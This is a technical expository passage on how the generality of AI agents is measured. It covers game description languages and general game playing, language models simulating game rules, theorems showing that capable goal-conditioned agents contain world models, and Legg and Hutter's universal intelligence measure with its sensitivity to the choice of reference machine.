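The candidate's original door hides the car with probability 1/3. Switching wins whenever the original door was wrong, so it wins with probability 2/3.

Suppose a tester swaps the 100 and the 0 and leaves every other line alone, so the doors, the moves and the candidate's information stay the same. The candidate now has to avoid the car. The original door has no car behind it with probability 2/3, so the best choice is to stay.

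A program that always switches averages about 67 points in the original game and 33 in the altered one, or 50 over the two versions. Any other program that ignores the payoffs also averages exactly 50, because each possible ending is worth 100 in one version and 0 in the other. A perfect player averages 67 in both. A fixed habit that happens to suit one goal can raise a raw count of achieved goals, but it doesn't raise the average over this pair of games.

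### Payoffs that depend on the past

In GDL, payoffs depend only on the final position. In Monty Hall, the "next" rules carry the car's location and the candidate's current door forward to that position, but not whether the candidate switched.

Suppose the tester wants to reward the candidate for finding the car without switching. Consider two plays of the game in which the car is behind door 2. In the first, the candidate chooses door 1, the random player opens door 3, and the candidate switches to door 2. In the second, the candidate starts with door 2, the random player opens door 3, and the candidate stays. Both plays end in the same position, so no payoff rule can score them differently. The tester has to add a fact such as "switched" and a rule that makes it true when the candidate switches.

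When the world description is fixed, GDL's goals are therefore graded end-state goals. Adding "switched" to the position is the same kind of change as adding a counter to the three-coins puzzle.

### Describing every finite game

Thielscher proved in 2011 that the extended language can describe every finite *extensive-form game*, which is a game represented as a tree. Each node is a point in the game, each branch is a move, and the endpoints give the payoffs. At some nodes the move may be random, with a probability for each branch. *Information sets* group the nodes that a player can't tell apart, for example because they differ only in an opponent's hidden card.

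The proof writes out this tree one node at a time:

1. Give every node its own fact, and make the fact for the root true at the start.
2. At each node where a player moves, number the branches, make each number a legal move, and add a "next" rule that leads to the corresponding child.
3. At each chance node, give the random player several moves with the same result if one branch is more likely than another. For a coin that lands tails two times out of three, two of three equally likely moves lead to tails.
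4. Use "sees" to send each player a number that identifies the current information set and reveals nothing else.
5. At each endpoint, add a "terminal" rule and the payoffs.

Thielscher showed that the resulting description has the same possible plays as the tree, with the same probabilities, payoffs and information. (The construction takes the probabilities to be fractions, so that a finite number of equally likely moves can reproduce them.)

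Only one path leads to each node of a tree, so the fact for the current node identifies the full history so far. Payoffs at the endpoints can therefore depend on that history in any way. The proof builds a new world description in which every state is a complete history, so the result is consistent with the limit in the previous example.

The proof does not guarantee a short description. Thielscher points out that a description built this way is about as large as the game tree. The tree for tic-tac-toe has 549,946 nodes, counting every possible order of moves, but Genesereth and Björnsson report that the game's usual GDL description takes fewer than 50 lines. Chess takes several hundred lines, although it has more than 10⁴⁰ positions. These descriptions are short because the games have regularities, such as one rule for a bishop applying all over the board, which an arbitrary tree may lack.

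Another language, Ludii, uses terms familiar to game designers, such as "board", "piece", "slide" and "hop". In *The Ludii Game Description Language is Universal*, Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2022) proved that it covers the same class of finite games. Their proof turns the game tree into a board and moves markers along its branches, with a separate copy of the tree for each player to track that player's information. They think this construction is unlikely to be an efficient way to write real games. Ludii's library of over 1,000 games is better evidence that people can use the language for games they care about.

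### What won the competition

Even a program that makes random legal moves accepts every game in the language, so the competition scores the quality of play.

The early winners relied on heuristics meant to work in many games, such as preferring positions with more legal moves. Cluneplayer, which won in 2005, used its study time to play practice games and assign weights to these heuristics. This method backfired in the 2006 final, which was played on a variant of checkers where players must capture when they can. Cluneplayer had given a high weight to limiting its opponent's moves, so it sacrificed its own pieces to force captures.

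*CADIAPLAYER* (Björnsson and Finnsson, 2009) describes a program that replaced this approach with *Monte Carlo tree search*. The program plays many simulated games to the end, partly at random, and averages the payoffs that follow each move. It then simulates the moves with better averages more often. CadiaPlayer won the competition in 2007, 2008 and 2012, and by 2013 almost every competitor used some version of its method.

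Monte Carlo tree search uses the payoff rules only to score the end of each simulated game. If a tester swaps the payoffs in Monty Hall, the averages change without anyone rewriting a heuristic. Averages over thousands of simulations can guide the search even when the goal is an opaque test, the kind that GPS's designers rejected, as long as some simulations succeed. But in a puzzle with four possible moves at every step and only one winning sequence, 50 moves long, random simulations would almost certainly all score 0, so the averages would not favour any move.

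The rules can also contain information that simulations don't reveal. Genesereth and Björnsson give the example of a game made from several unrelated games. If it has two parts and a player makes one of ten moves in each part every turn, there are 100 combinations, but a program that detects the separation can search the ten moves in each part independently. The program can often find such a separation in time proportional to the length of the game's description. A description that listed every node of the combined game tree would be far longer and would make the two parts harder to detect.

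AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, also uses tree search, but it first trains a neural network for each game. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, this makes it less general because people have to design the network's input and output layers. General game players generate the equivalent from the rules.

### Language models working from the rules

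A language model can read GDL too, but a player also has to work out correctly what each move does. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) tested four models on 35 games and compared their answers with those of an exact GDL simulator. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave these results:

| Task | Completely correct |
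|---|---|
| Give the position after one set of moves | 95.6% |
| List all legal moves | 83.9% |
| Give the position after five given sets of moves | 73.4% |
| Choose five legal sets of moves and give the final position | 65.3% |

On the five-step task, replacing the names in the rules with random strings lowered the score from 73.4% to 64.3%, and replacing them with unrelated dictionary words lowered it to 52.3%. Misleading names also did more harm than random ones in planning.

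Some errors came from models assuming sensible rules that the game didn't include. In a game called *farmers*, a player who buys one commodity loses any stock of other kinds, apparently because the game's author forgot the rules to carry it forward. The models kept the stock anyway. These tasks didn't test payoffs, but a model might make the same mistake about a goal. For example, a model that knows the Monty Hall problem might assume that the candidate always wants the car.

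Researchers can have a language model write a simulator for a game instead of simulating the game itself. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules in English and records of five games. The model wrote a Python program that computes legal moves, new positions and payoffs, and revised it when the program failed tests based on those records. Tree search used the finished program to choose moves, with 1,000 simulations per move. The model therefore has to translate the goal accurately from a sentence into code, with the risks described in the previous section.

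The researchers tested the system on ten games, including four they had invented, and it matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro playing directly in nine. In the five games without hidden information, it played about as well as the same search with the true rules. Gin rummy was the hardest game to translate because of its complicated scoring. After 500 calls to the language model, the program still got only about three-quarters of test transitions right. Gin rummy still counts as one of the nine successes because Gemini often forfeited when it played directly, so that result is poor evidence that the search achieved its goal.

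A program that passes every test may still encode the wrong goal. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies a small board game with a tie-break rule based on the pieces left when the move limit is reached. The rule decides 2.5% of random games but about half of games between competent players. A simulator without the rule can pass a test based on random games and be over 98% accurate on the positions its planner visits. Yet in 4,800 games, the player using that simulator scored 40.4%, counting draws as half, compared with 49.5% for a player using the correct rules.

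The chance that N random games all miss a rule is (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the probability that the rule comes up in one game. With p = 2.5% and five games, that is about 88%. Complete written rules reduce this risk. Aguilar Martín had left the tie-break out of the English description. The language models generally translated the rules they were given, but they didn't infer the tie-break, even from examples chosen to show it.

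Even the translation is difficult for small models. In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model on 23 games and tested it on seven others, with one attempt per program. Training raised its overall score on automatic checks from 47.3% to 53.2%, compared with 66.7% for GPT-4o. Its score on checks of whether the code followed the game's rules rose only from 8.5% to 14.4%. The code usually had the right functions, but they didn't implement the game correctly. The researchers didn't test how well a planner would play using these programs.

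### Telling a good searcher from a good heuristic

A weak search method can win games if it has an excellent heuristic, and a strong method can lose with a bad one. A Google DeepMind study from September 2026 addresses this problem directly. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, divide a player into two parts:

- The *mechanism* is the same in every game. It decides which moves to explore, how to combine the results, and which move to play.
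- The *knowledge* is specific to one game. It suggests promising moves, estimates the value of positions, and guesses any hidden information.

A language model repeatedly rewrote the code for both parts, and the system kept the versions that scored well on 50 training games. To score a mechanism m with knowledge κ, the system also played the same game with the same knowledge and a fixed reference mechanism, PUCT, the search rule used in AlphaZero. If F is the average payoff and U the highest possible payoff, the new mechanism's *amplification* is

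Amp = (F(m, κ) − F(PUCT, κ)) / (U − F(PUCT, κ))

with a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero, and with the result limited to the range from −1 to 1.

Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss 0. If PUCT wins 60% of games and the new mechanism wins 70% with the same heuristic, its amplification is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, meaning it closes a quarter of the gap between PUCT and a perfect score. A better heuristic would raise both win rates, so we wouldn't credit the mechanism with all of the improvement. A related score compares the player with its own heuristic alone, without search. If the heuristic wins half its games, the search closes 0.2/0.5 = 40% of the gap between the heuristic and a perfect score.

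The system scored new heuristics in a similar way, by testing them with PUCT or on their own. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this favours heuristics that suit PUCT, which would tend to make PUCT harder to beat.

They ran the whole process five times and compared the resulting mechanisms with 15 established forms of Monte Carlo tree search, with 50 milliseconds per move. The table shows how often the new mechanisms ranked above PUCT.

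| Test set | Games | Share of games ranked above PUCT |
|---|---|---|
| Training games | 50 | 65.2% |
| Existing games not used in training | 19 | 62.2% |
| Newly generated games | 360 | 70.4% |
| Games with trained neural networks as heuristics | 17 | 52.9% |

The advantage carried over to unfamiliar games, but with neural networks it was too small to distinguish from chance. On the 19 existing games, all 16 methods used the same new heuristics, so differences in knowledge can't explain the result. One of the discovered mechanisms explores more widely when a position offers many moves and increases exploration by a further 25% when the game has hidden information. Neither adjustment requires identifying the game.

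Knowledge still mattered more against specialised programs. At medium and high difficulty, these programs won nearly every game. Even against their easiest settings, the general player scored only 32–41% in Othello, at most 10% in Go on a small board, and at most 7% in chess. Li and colleagues conclude that search improves whatever evaluation is available but can't replace missing knowledge.

These results partly support both sides of the dispute over retargetable search. The search mechanism transferred across games, as Wentworth would expect, but the player depended heavily on heuristics, as Shah argued. Its position estimates are specific to each game because they depend on the payoffs. Every game in these tests had its own rules as well as its own payoffs, so the results don't show how much of a player's knowledge would remain useful if only the payoffs changed.

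### Why chess methods fail in poker

GDL needs only two extra keywords to describe card games, but those keywords make playing much harder. Thielscher's *GDL-II* gives rules for dealing one card to each of two players, who each see only their own card. A full deck allows 52 × 51 = 2,652 possible deals, and a player who has seen their own card still has to consider 51 of them. In Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which players don't see each other's moves, keeping an exact list of possible positions becomes practically impossible after a few moves.

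Hidden information also changes what counts as good play. In chess, an opponent gains little by predicting your next move, because they will see it before they reply. But suppose one player hides a coin in either hand and the other guesses which hand holds it. If the hider always chooses the left hand, an opponent who knows this wins every time. Choosing a hand at random, with equal probability, guarantees the hider an even chance.

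A search that averages simulated games against a random guesser can't discover the advantage of mixing, because each hand wins half the time and so does any mixture of the two. If the program then picks the hand with the slightly better average, an opponent who can predict its choice will beat it. The payoff rule doesn't specify how the opponent plays, so a tester has to decide whether success means beating particular opponents or being safe against the best possible one.

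*Exploitability* measures this kind of safety. It is the average amount a player could gain by switching from a given policy to the best reply to it while the other players keep using it. A policy with zero exploitability is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Standard Monte Carlo tree search doesn't minimise exploitability, and methods designed to do so often work poorly in games with many players or very many possible moves.

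Li and colleagues measured exploitability in two small poker games and Liar's dice, although their system had never optimised for it. The new mechanism alone did better than PUCT with a tenth to a twentieth as many simulations. With the new heuristics for moves and positions added, exploitability was 0.91 in Leduc poker and 0.47 in Liar's dice, still well above zero. Adding the new method for guessing hidden cards raised it to 1.21 and 0.57. Because that method inferred the cards partly from the opponent's actions, an opponent could mislead it by bluffing.

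## Checking that the goals are achieved, and to what depth

A perfect player finds the car in two-thirds of Monty Hall games, so a program that finds it in 60% of them has little room to improve. In a game that a perfect player always wins, 60% would be a poor score.

*General agents contain world models*, by Jonathan Richens and three colleagues at Google DeepMind, defines a general agent partly by comparing its chance of success with the best possible chance. The paper proves that any agent that does well enough on deep enough goals must have learned how its world works. The proof needs surprisingly few goals, and they are odd.

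### Failure rate and depth

The search process in the theorem is a *goal-conditioned policy*, a policy that takes a goal as an input. Its *failure rate* on a goal is the fraction by which its chance of success falls below the best possible chance. The Monty Hall program wins 60% of games when the best possible rate is 66.7%, so its failure rate is 1 − 0.60/0.667 = 0.10.

Richens and colleagues build goals out of subgoals. A subgoal requires the agent to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal is a sequence of subgoals in a fixed order, or several alternative sequences joined by "or". Its *depth* is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. "Fetch the parcel, take it to room 2, then take it to room 4" has depth 3.

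A *bounded goal-conditioned agent* has a failure rate δ and a maximum depth n. For every goal of depth n or less, it satisfies

chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance

The goal on which the agent does worst determines δ. In the delivery world, the program that always returns the plan "right" achieves half of all reachability goals, but its δ is 1 because it never delivers the parcel and a perfect planner always does.

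### Bets that reveal a probability

Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The theorem says that anyone who can query the agent's policy can compute an estimate of P whose error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, an agent with no failures reveals the probability to within 0.10 at depth 51 and to within 0.05 at depth 201. An agent that loses half of the best possible chance of success still reveals it to within 0.14 at depth 51. Greater depth can make up for an even higher failure rate. At depth 501, an agent that loses 90% of that chance (δ = 0.9) reveals the probability to within 0.10.

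The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states and fixed rules, in which the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and never acts at random.

The proof asks the agent to bet. Take the slippery floor in room 3 again, and let P be the probability that moving right from there gets the robot to room 4. The robot starts in room 2, and the tester chooses a number k and gives it this goal:

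- *either* move left first, and then succeed in at most k of the first 25 attempts to move right from room 3,
- *or* move right first, and then succeed in more than k of them.

After its first move, the robot can only keep returning to room 3 and trying again. It can't influence how many attempts succeed, so its first move is a bet on whether more than k will.

If P = 0.6, the chance of at most 14 successes is 41% and the chance of at most 15 is 58%. A perfect robot therefore bets on "more than k" up to k = 14 and on "at most k" from k = 15. The tester raises k until the bet changes and divides by 25, which gives 15/25 = 0.6. A robot with a higher failure rate can bet wrongly when the two chances are close, so the change may come early or late:

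| Failure rate | Values of k where the bet can change | Possible estimates of P | Error allowed by the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 14 to 16 | 0.56 to 0.64 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 12 to 18 | 0.48 to 0.72 | 0.31 |

The first move is one subgoal, and each attempt adds two (one for trying and one for the result), so 25 attempts give a depth of 51.

When an action has only one possible outcome, the error is zero. A single attempt is enough, because a robot that bets on an impossible outcome always fails. The probabilities of rare events are harder to determine. If P is 0.001, the error bound at depth 51 is 0.006 even for a perfect agent, which is six times P. An agent may therefore do well at that depth without knowing about events that happen once in a thousand tries.

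### Why immediate goals reveal nothing

Richens and colleagues also considered agents that only have to achieve goals about the next state. Suppose such an agent has to open a door at the next step and pulls the left lever instead of the right one. The left lever might work 90% of the time and the right one 10%, or both might work 1% of the time. To make this choice, the agent only needs to know that no other action is more likely to open the door.

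They proved that even perfect performance on every goal of this kind puts no limit on any transition probability, because the agent's choices are always consistent with a world in which all actions have the same effects. In a world with 20 states, an agent can achieve over a million such goals perfectly without revealing any transition probability, whereas 25 bets at depth 51 are enough to estimate one.

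### An experiment with imperfect agents

Real agents tend to do well on some goals and fail others completely, which makes δ equal to 1 and the bound useless. Richens and colleagues tested whether their method would still work in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length. They then estimated every transition probability from the agents' first moves, using a simplified set of bets.

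At every depth, each agent failed some goals completely, but the estimates were still fairly accurate. At depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. The error fell roughly as one over the square root of the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate stayed within 4%, as the theorem would predict for agents that met its conditions.

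Asking the same agent deeper questions soon stopped reducing the error. For agents trained on 500 steps, the average error was 0.157 at depth 50 and 0.155 at depth 600. These agents chose their bets by planning with their own estimates of the probabilities, so deeper questions could only recover those estimates more precisely, including any mistakes in them.

Another limitation is that the agents were designed with an explicit model of the world, so it was no surprise that their behaviour revealed one. The experiment supports the extraction method but doesn't test whether an agent trained without an explicit model would develop one.

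### How few goals the proof needs

The theorem assumes a low failure rate on every goal up to depth n, but the proof uses only one bet for each value of k, which is a small fraction of the goals in the full language. With 25 attempts, the proof uses 25 goals for each transition, and a tester who repeatedly halves the range of k needs only about five queries.

These few goals are simple ideas but long when written out. The language cannot express "at most k" directly, so each bet has to list every possible order of successes and failures, a total of 2²⁵ = 33,554,432 alternatives.

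Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proved that goals with only two alternatives are enough. The tester offers a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. If the probability of success, P, is 0.8, for example, seven successes in a row have a 21% chance, a single failure has a 20% chance, and eight successes have a 17% chance. A perfect agent prefers seven successes to one failure, but one failure to eight successes. From those two choices, the tester can infer that P lies between about 0.796 and 0.812, at a depth of only 17. With longer runs, the error falls roughly as log n / n, faster than in the original general bound.

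Some of these bets have almost no chance of success. If P = 0.5, a run of 25 successes happens about once in 34 million tries. A tester could not measure the failure rate on such a goal by watching the agent, and in practice would look only at which bet it chose.

Cifuentes also extended the original theorem to agents that act at random, provided δ is below 0.5. An agent that chooses between two bets by tossing a coin picks the better one half the time, so its failure rate on these goals is at most 0.5 even if it knows nothing about the odds.

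The theorem holds even for agents that can't see which state they are in. There is no time limit, so after the first move an agent can wander at random and will eventually make all the attempts. Cifuentes concludes that these goals don't require intelligent movement. They test whether the agent knows one probability and can do the arithmetic. A penalty for slowness might make the result false.

For a measure of generality, the depth and choice of goals therefore matter more than the size of the goal language. But the theorem doesn't show that an agent that does well on the bets will achieve anything else. An agent could place every bet correctly, carry it out, and stand still when given any other goal. Its policy would contain enough information to plan for other goals, but the agent wouldn't use that information. Richens and colleagues similarly say that their theorem proves the policy contains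 a world model, not that the agent plans with it. A large enough table of memorised answers would also contain a world model.

### When failures compound

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu et al., 2026) argues that no realistic agent can keep a low failure rate on all goals as depth increases. It proves this for deterministic, memoryless policies that are not already optimal. Suppose an agent's chance of achieving some goal is 95% of the best possible. If it must achieve that goal 14 times, returning to the start each time, its chance is at most 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 49% of the best possible. With 45 repetitions, it is less than 10%.

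The result is weaker than it sounds because it covers only policies without memory. One possible goal is "move left from room 2, and later move right from room 2", with the parcel in the same place both times. A deterministic robot without memory always fails at this goal because it makes the same move whenever it is in the same state, while a robot with memory can always succeed. The robot without memory therefore already has a failure rate of 1 at depth 2, with no need for repetition. An agent with memory could in principle have 95% of the best possible chance of success on one goal and be perfect on all others, which would keep its failure rate at 5% at every depth.

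Even an agent with memory will probably repeat a mistake if it falls short because it is wrong about the world. This affects the bound of Richens and colleagues. Suppose an agent loses 1% of the best possible chance with each subgoal, so that 1 − δ = 0.99ⁿ. For P = 0.5, the bound falls to a minimum of 0.12 at a depth of about 100, then rises to 0.39 by depth 500. Beyond a certain depth, we therefore learn less from further testing about what such an agent knows.

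### Certifying one transition at a time

Lu and colleagues propose to certify an agent separately for each transition. An agent that is wrong about a corridor it never uses can then still earn credit for knowing how a door works. Their bets are slightly different. They ask the agent to choose between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1 successes out of m attempts. For δ below 0.5, the error on a certified transition is at most

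1 / (2(m + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

When Lu and colleagues compare this bound with the earlier one, they put the same number into both formulas. But it counts attempts in theirs and subgoals in the other, which makes the earlier bound look about 1.4 times as large as it should. At equal depth and P = 0.5, the bounds are:

| Failure rate | Attempts | Depth | Richens and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
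|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 51 | 0.100 | 0.019 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 51 | 0.105 | 0.055 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 51 | 0.112 | 0.115 |
| 0 | 100 | 201 | 0.050 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 201 | 0.053 | 0.037 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 201 | 0.056 | 0.092 |

The new bound is much better when the agent rarely fails and worse when it often does. Exactly 50 and exactly 51 successes are almost equally likely, so an agent loses little by choosing the wrong one, and a tester can't learn much from its choice. More attempts don't fix this, because the second term of the formula doesn't depend on m. Some of the improvement was already available, because Richens and colleagues also give an approximation for low failure rates and large depths in which the error shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

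### The true probability as an anchor

The certification method requires the true value of P as an input. It certifies the transition only if that value falls inside the range implied by the agent's bets, then reports an estimate of P from the same bets. This excludes estimates that are too far from the true value, so the certified ones are bound to look accurate.

Lu and colleagues describe P as an external reference, which a tester might get from a simulator or logged data, and say that they are not trying to reconstruct the whole world. Used this way, the method checks whether an agent agrees with facts the tester already has, but can't uncover new ones.

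Some outside reference is hard to avoid. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent does badly on a set of goals, a tester can construct a different world in which the same behaviour counts as competent. Behaviour alone doesn't show which world is real. Richens and colleagues can do without the true probabilities only because they assume the agent has a low failure rate. Checking that assumption would require knowing the best possible chance of success, which depends on the true probabilities.

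A second weakness is that the method checks only the agent's first move. An agent that chose the right first move each time and then did nothing would pass. The certificate is therefore evidence of what the agent knows about a transition, but it doesn't measure how often the agent achieves the goals.

In tests on another world with 20 states and 5 actions, fewer transitions earned certificates as the standard rose. With an allowed failure rate of 1%, 26.0% of the transitions tested passed at 25 attempts, 7.3% at 100 and 3.2% at 400. With 15% allowed, the figures were 53.5%, 40.2% and 35.0%. Lu and colleagues also placed a key and a door at certified transitions in a 625-state maze, and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door but often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper. The maze test is a useful illustration, though the researchers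 chose the locations after seeing which transitions had passed.

### Agents trained on temporal formulas

The theorems leave open how well trained agents do on goals that people might actually set. Several research groups have trained neural networks to pursue LTL formulas that they did not see in training. Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, compared three methods:

- LTL2Action feeds the structure of the formula into a neural network and updates the formula as the agent satisfies parts of it.
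- GCRL-LTL learns to reach one kind of place at a time and plans a route through the formula's automaton. It doesn't consider what comes next while carrying out a step, so its routes can be inefficient.
- DeepLTL lists the ways to satisfy the formula as sequences of steps, each of the form "reach this while avoiding that". It trains on random sequences that gradually get longer. When it receives a new formula, it follows the sequence with the best predicted result.

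The test worlds were a grid of letters, a simulated robot among coloured zones, and a flat world with overlapping coloured regions. Each agent trained for 15 million steps and then attempted 16 complex formulas. The table gives the average success rate over the formulas in each world.

| World | Formulas | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 5 | 62% | 94% | 99% |
| Coloured zones | 6 | 62% | 87% | 93% |
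| Overlapping regions | 5 | 59% | 58% | 97% |

The averages don't show how widely success rates varied between formulas. In the last world, LTL2Action succeeded every time on one formula and only 7% of the time on another, and GCRL-LTL failed every time on one formula. DeepLTL's lowest success rate was 86%, which is at most 14 percentage points below the best possible rate.

DeepLTL was also faster on most formulas. On the first letter formula, it took about 10 steps on average, compared with 15 for GCRL-LTL and 29 for LTL2Action. The failure rate doesn't reflect this difference, because it measures only whether the agent eventually succeeds.

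DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL also accept goals that never end, such as visiting the blue and green zones again and again. On six goals of this kind, DeepLTL completed between 1.3 and 2.6 times as many rounds per episode as GCRL-LTL. Because every episode ends, these tests measure the rate of progress and can't confirm that an agent would go on forever.

The formulas were new to the agents but used familiar letters and colours, so the success rates show that the agents can combine familiar subgoals in new ways. The goals were also shallow, with at most about five places to visit. At depth 5 and P = 0.5, the bound of Richens and colleagues allows an error of up to 0.35 even for a perfect agent, so success on such goals guarantees very little about what an agent knows. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) adds formulas with longer sequences and more things to avoid.

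## Scoring by environments, with goals folded in

DeepLTL receives its goal as a formula before it acts, but the best-known universal measure of intelligence scores agents that receive no stated goal. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, began with an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then had to decide how an agent would learn its goal. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one goal. Explaining it in words would exclude agents without language, and doesn't work well even with dogs and cats. So they had the environment reward the agent, as in animal training and reinforcement learning.

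### A sum over all environments

In this framework, an environment μ is a computable rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward, based on everything that has happened so far. Legg and Hutter include every such rule whose total reward never exceeds 1. If V(π, μ) is the total reward that an agent π can expect in μ, the agent's *universal intelligence* is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

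The sum runs over all these environments. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ on some fixed universal computer, called the *reference machine*. Each extra bit in K(μ) halves the environment's weight.

The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give more weight to environments with shorter programs, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Someone who sees the series 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. No program can compute K for every environment, so Legg and Hutter offer the sum as a definition of intelligence, not as a practical test.

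Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it plays only chess. A simple program that records which action brought the most reward after each observation scores higher because it can learn some pattern in many environments. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run exactly, scores highest. It considers every environment consistent with its history, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

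### One maze, three environments

Suppose a user has three goals for a robot in a maze: reach the exit; pick up the key and then reach the exit; or pick up the key, the lamp and the rope in that order and return to the start. A planning researcher would call this one world with three goals. Legg and Hutter's sum counts it as three environments, because the rule that gives the reward is part of the environment. They acknowledge that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that observes the environment and rewards the agent, but for their purposes they found it sufficient to "fold" that system into the environment.

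If the shortest programs for the three environments have 5, 8 and 12 bits, the weights are:

| Goal | Program length | Weight | Share of the three weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 5 bits | 1/32 | 88.3% |
| Key, then exit | 8 bits | 1/256 | 11.0% |
| Key, lamp, rope, then start | 12 bits | 1/4096 | 0.7% |

Real programs would be much longer because they also have to describe the maze. But if describing the walls adds 100 bits to each program, all three weights shrink by the same factor and the shares don't change.

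An agent that earns the full reward for the first goal and nothing for the others scores 128/4096 on these three environments. An agent that achieves only the second and third scores 17/4096, less than a seventh as much, although it achieves more goals and harder ones.

The goals that dominate the sum are simple to describe but not always easy to achieve. Go, for example, has short rules but is hard to play well. A goal that needs a more expressive goal language also doesn't always need a longer program. No LDLf formula can require a robot to spend as many moments in room 1 as in room 3, but a program can check this with just a counter. The reward can depend on the whole history, so adding a condition over time doesn't change the rest of the world description.

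Folding the goal into the environment gives the assessor a single number without having to choose a goal language. It also lets the assessor compare agents that share no language. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, point out that tests for young children and animals generally use rewards for this reason. The range of goals is still limited, because some preferences, such as a cap on average breakages, don't correspond to any reward.

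### What the agent has to find out for itself

An agent that has to infer its goal from rewards can score badly even if it is excellent at planning. Suppose one of 100 closed boxes contains a prize. The prize is worth 1 if a robot opens the right box first, and each wrong box it opens halves that value. A robot that knows which box to open scores 1. A robot that doesn't know can do no better than open the boxes one after another, which earns about 0.02 on average over the 100 possible locations. A robot that knew the right box but planned badly might also score 0.02. The score depends on both learning and search, so it can't be used to tell these two robots apart.

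This score is also a poor measure of whether an agent is retargetable, because there is no goal input to change. Some environments in the sum come close to testing this. One might display a goal in the observation, reward the agent for achieving it, and then display another. But its program would need an interpreter for the goal language. If the interpreter adds 200 bits, the environment's weight shrinks by a factor of 2²⁰⁰, so ignoring every displayed goal barely lowers an agent's score.

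Legg and Hutter also chose not to count the computation an agent uses. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human for having a smaller brain. They don't mind if an agent gets its score from a huge table of precomputed answers. Blind generate-and-test could therefore do very well on this measure, given a correct model of its environment and enough time.

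### How the reference machine changes the ranking

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Switching to another reference machine changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. Even a small constant can reverse a ranking. If the three maze programs take 12, 8 and 5 bits on another machine, the agent that only reaches the exit scores 1/4096, and its rival scores 144/4096. Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines.

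Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the effect can be almost total if the machine is unrestricted. Suppose AIXI, built for some reference machine, begins by moving left. A trap environment gives no reward forever if the agent's first move is left, and the maximum reward forever otherwise. A second machine runs an ordinary program only if its input starts with ten zeros, and runs the trap on any other input. Random input starts with ten zeros once in 1,024 times, so the trap has a weight of 1023/1024. (This version of the measure counts every program for an environment, not only the shortest.) On the second machine, AIXI scores at most 1/1024, and an agent that starts with any other move scores at least 1023/1024.

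The same method can make a bad policy look good. Leike and Hutter show that any computable policy, even "do nothing", scores arbitrarily close to the highest possible score on some machine. Such a machine gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy and gives no reward forever after it deviates. For agents with a fixed lifetime, another machine gives every policy the same score by scrambling the agent's actions with random bits before they take effect.

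Prediction doesn't have this problem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that when a program predicts a computable sequence, changing the machine adds at most a constant number of errors. A predictor sees the right answer after every guess, whereas an agent that avoids an action because it expects disaster never finds out whether it was wrong.

One natural reply is to exclude strange machines like the one with ten zeros. Markus Müller tried to do this by scoring each machine on how easily the others can simulate it, but the calculation has no stable solution. Another proposal accepts a machine only if there are short translators in both directions between it and a reference machine. The strange machine passes easily in one direction, because it can run any ordinary program with ten extra bits. In the other direction, the translator has to describe the trap, and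 the length of that description depends on the reference machine, which somebody still has to choose. Leike and Hutter also discuss making AIXI explore more, but that changes the agent without changing the scoring.

The trap works because AIXI doesn't know which actions will bring a reward. A planner with a correct description of the environment and the goal would not move left. A perfect planner with this information earns the best possible reward in every environment, so no choice of weights could rank another agent above it. The most extreme of these results therefore comes from withholding the goal and the world description. The weights would still affect the ranking of imperfect planners.

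### Giving the goal its own weight

Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, separated the goal from the environment again. Goertzel's later restatement in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) defines an agent's *pragmatic general intelligence*. Leaving out a term for how long each goal should take, the formula is

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × V(π, μ, g)

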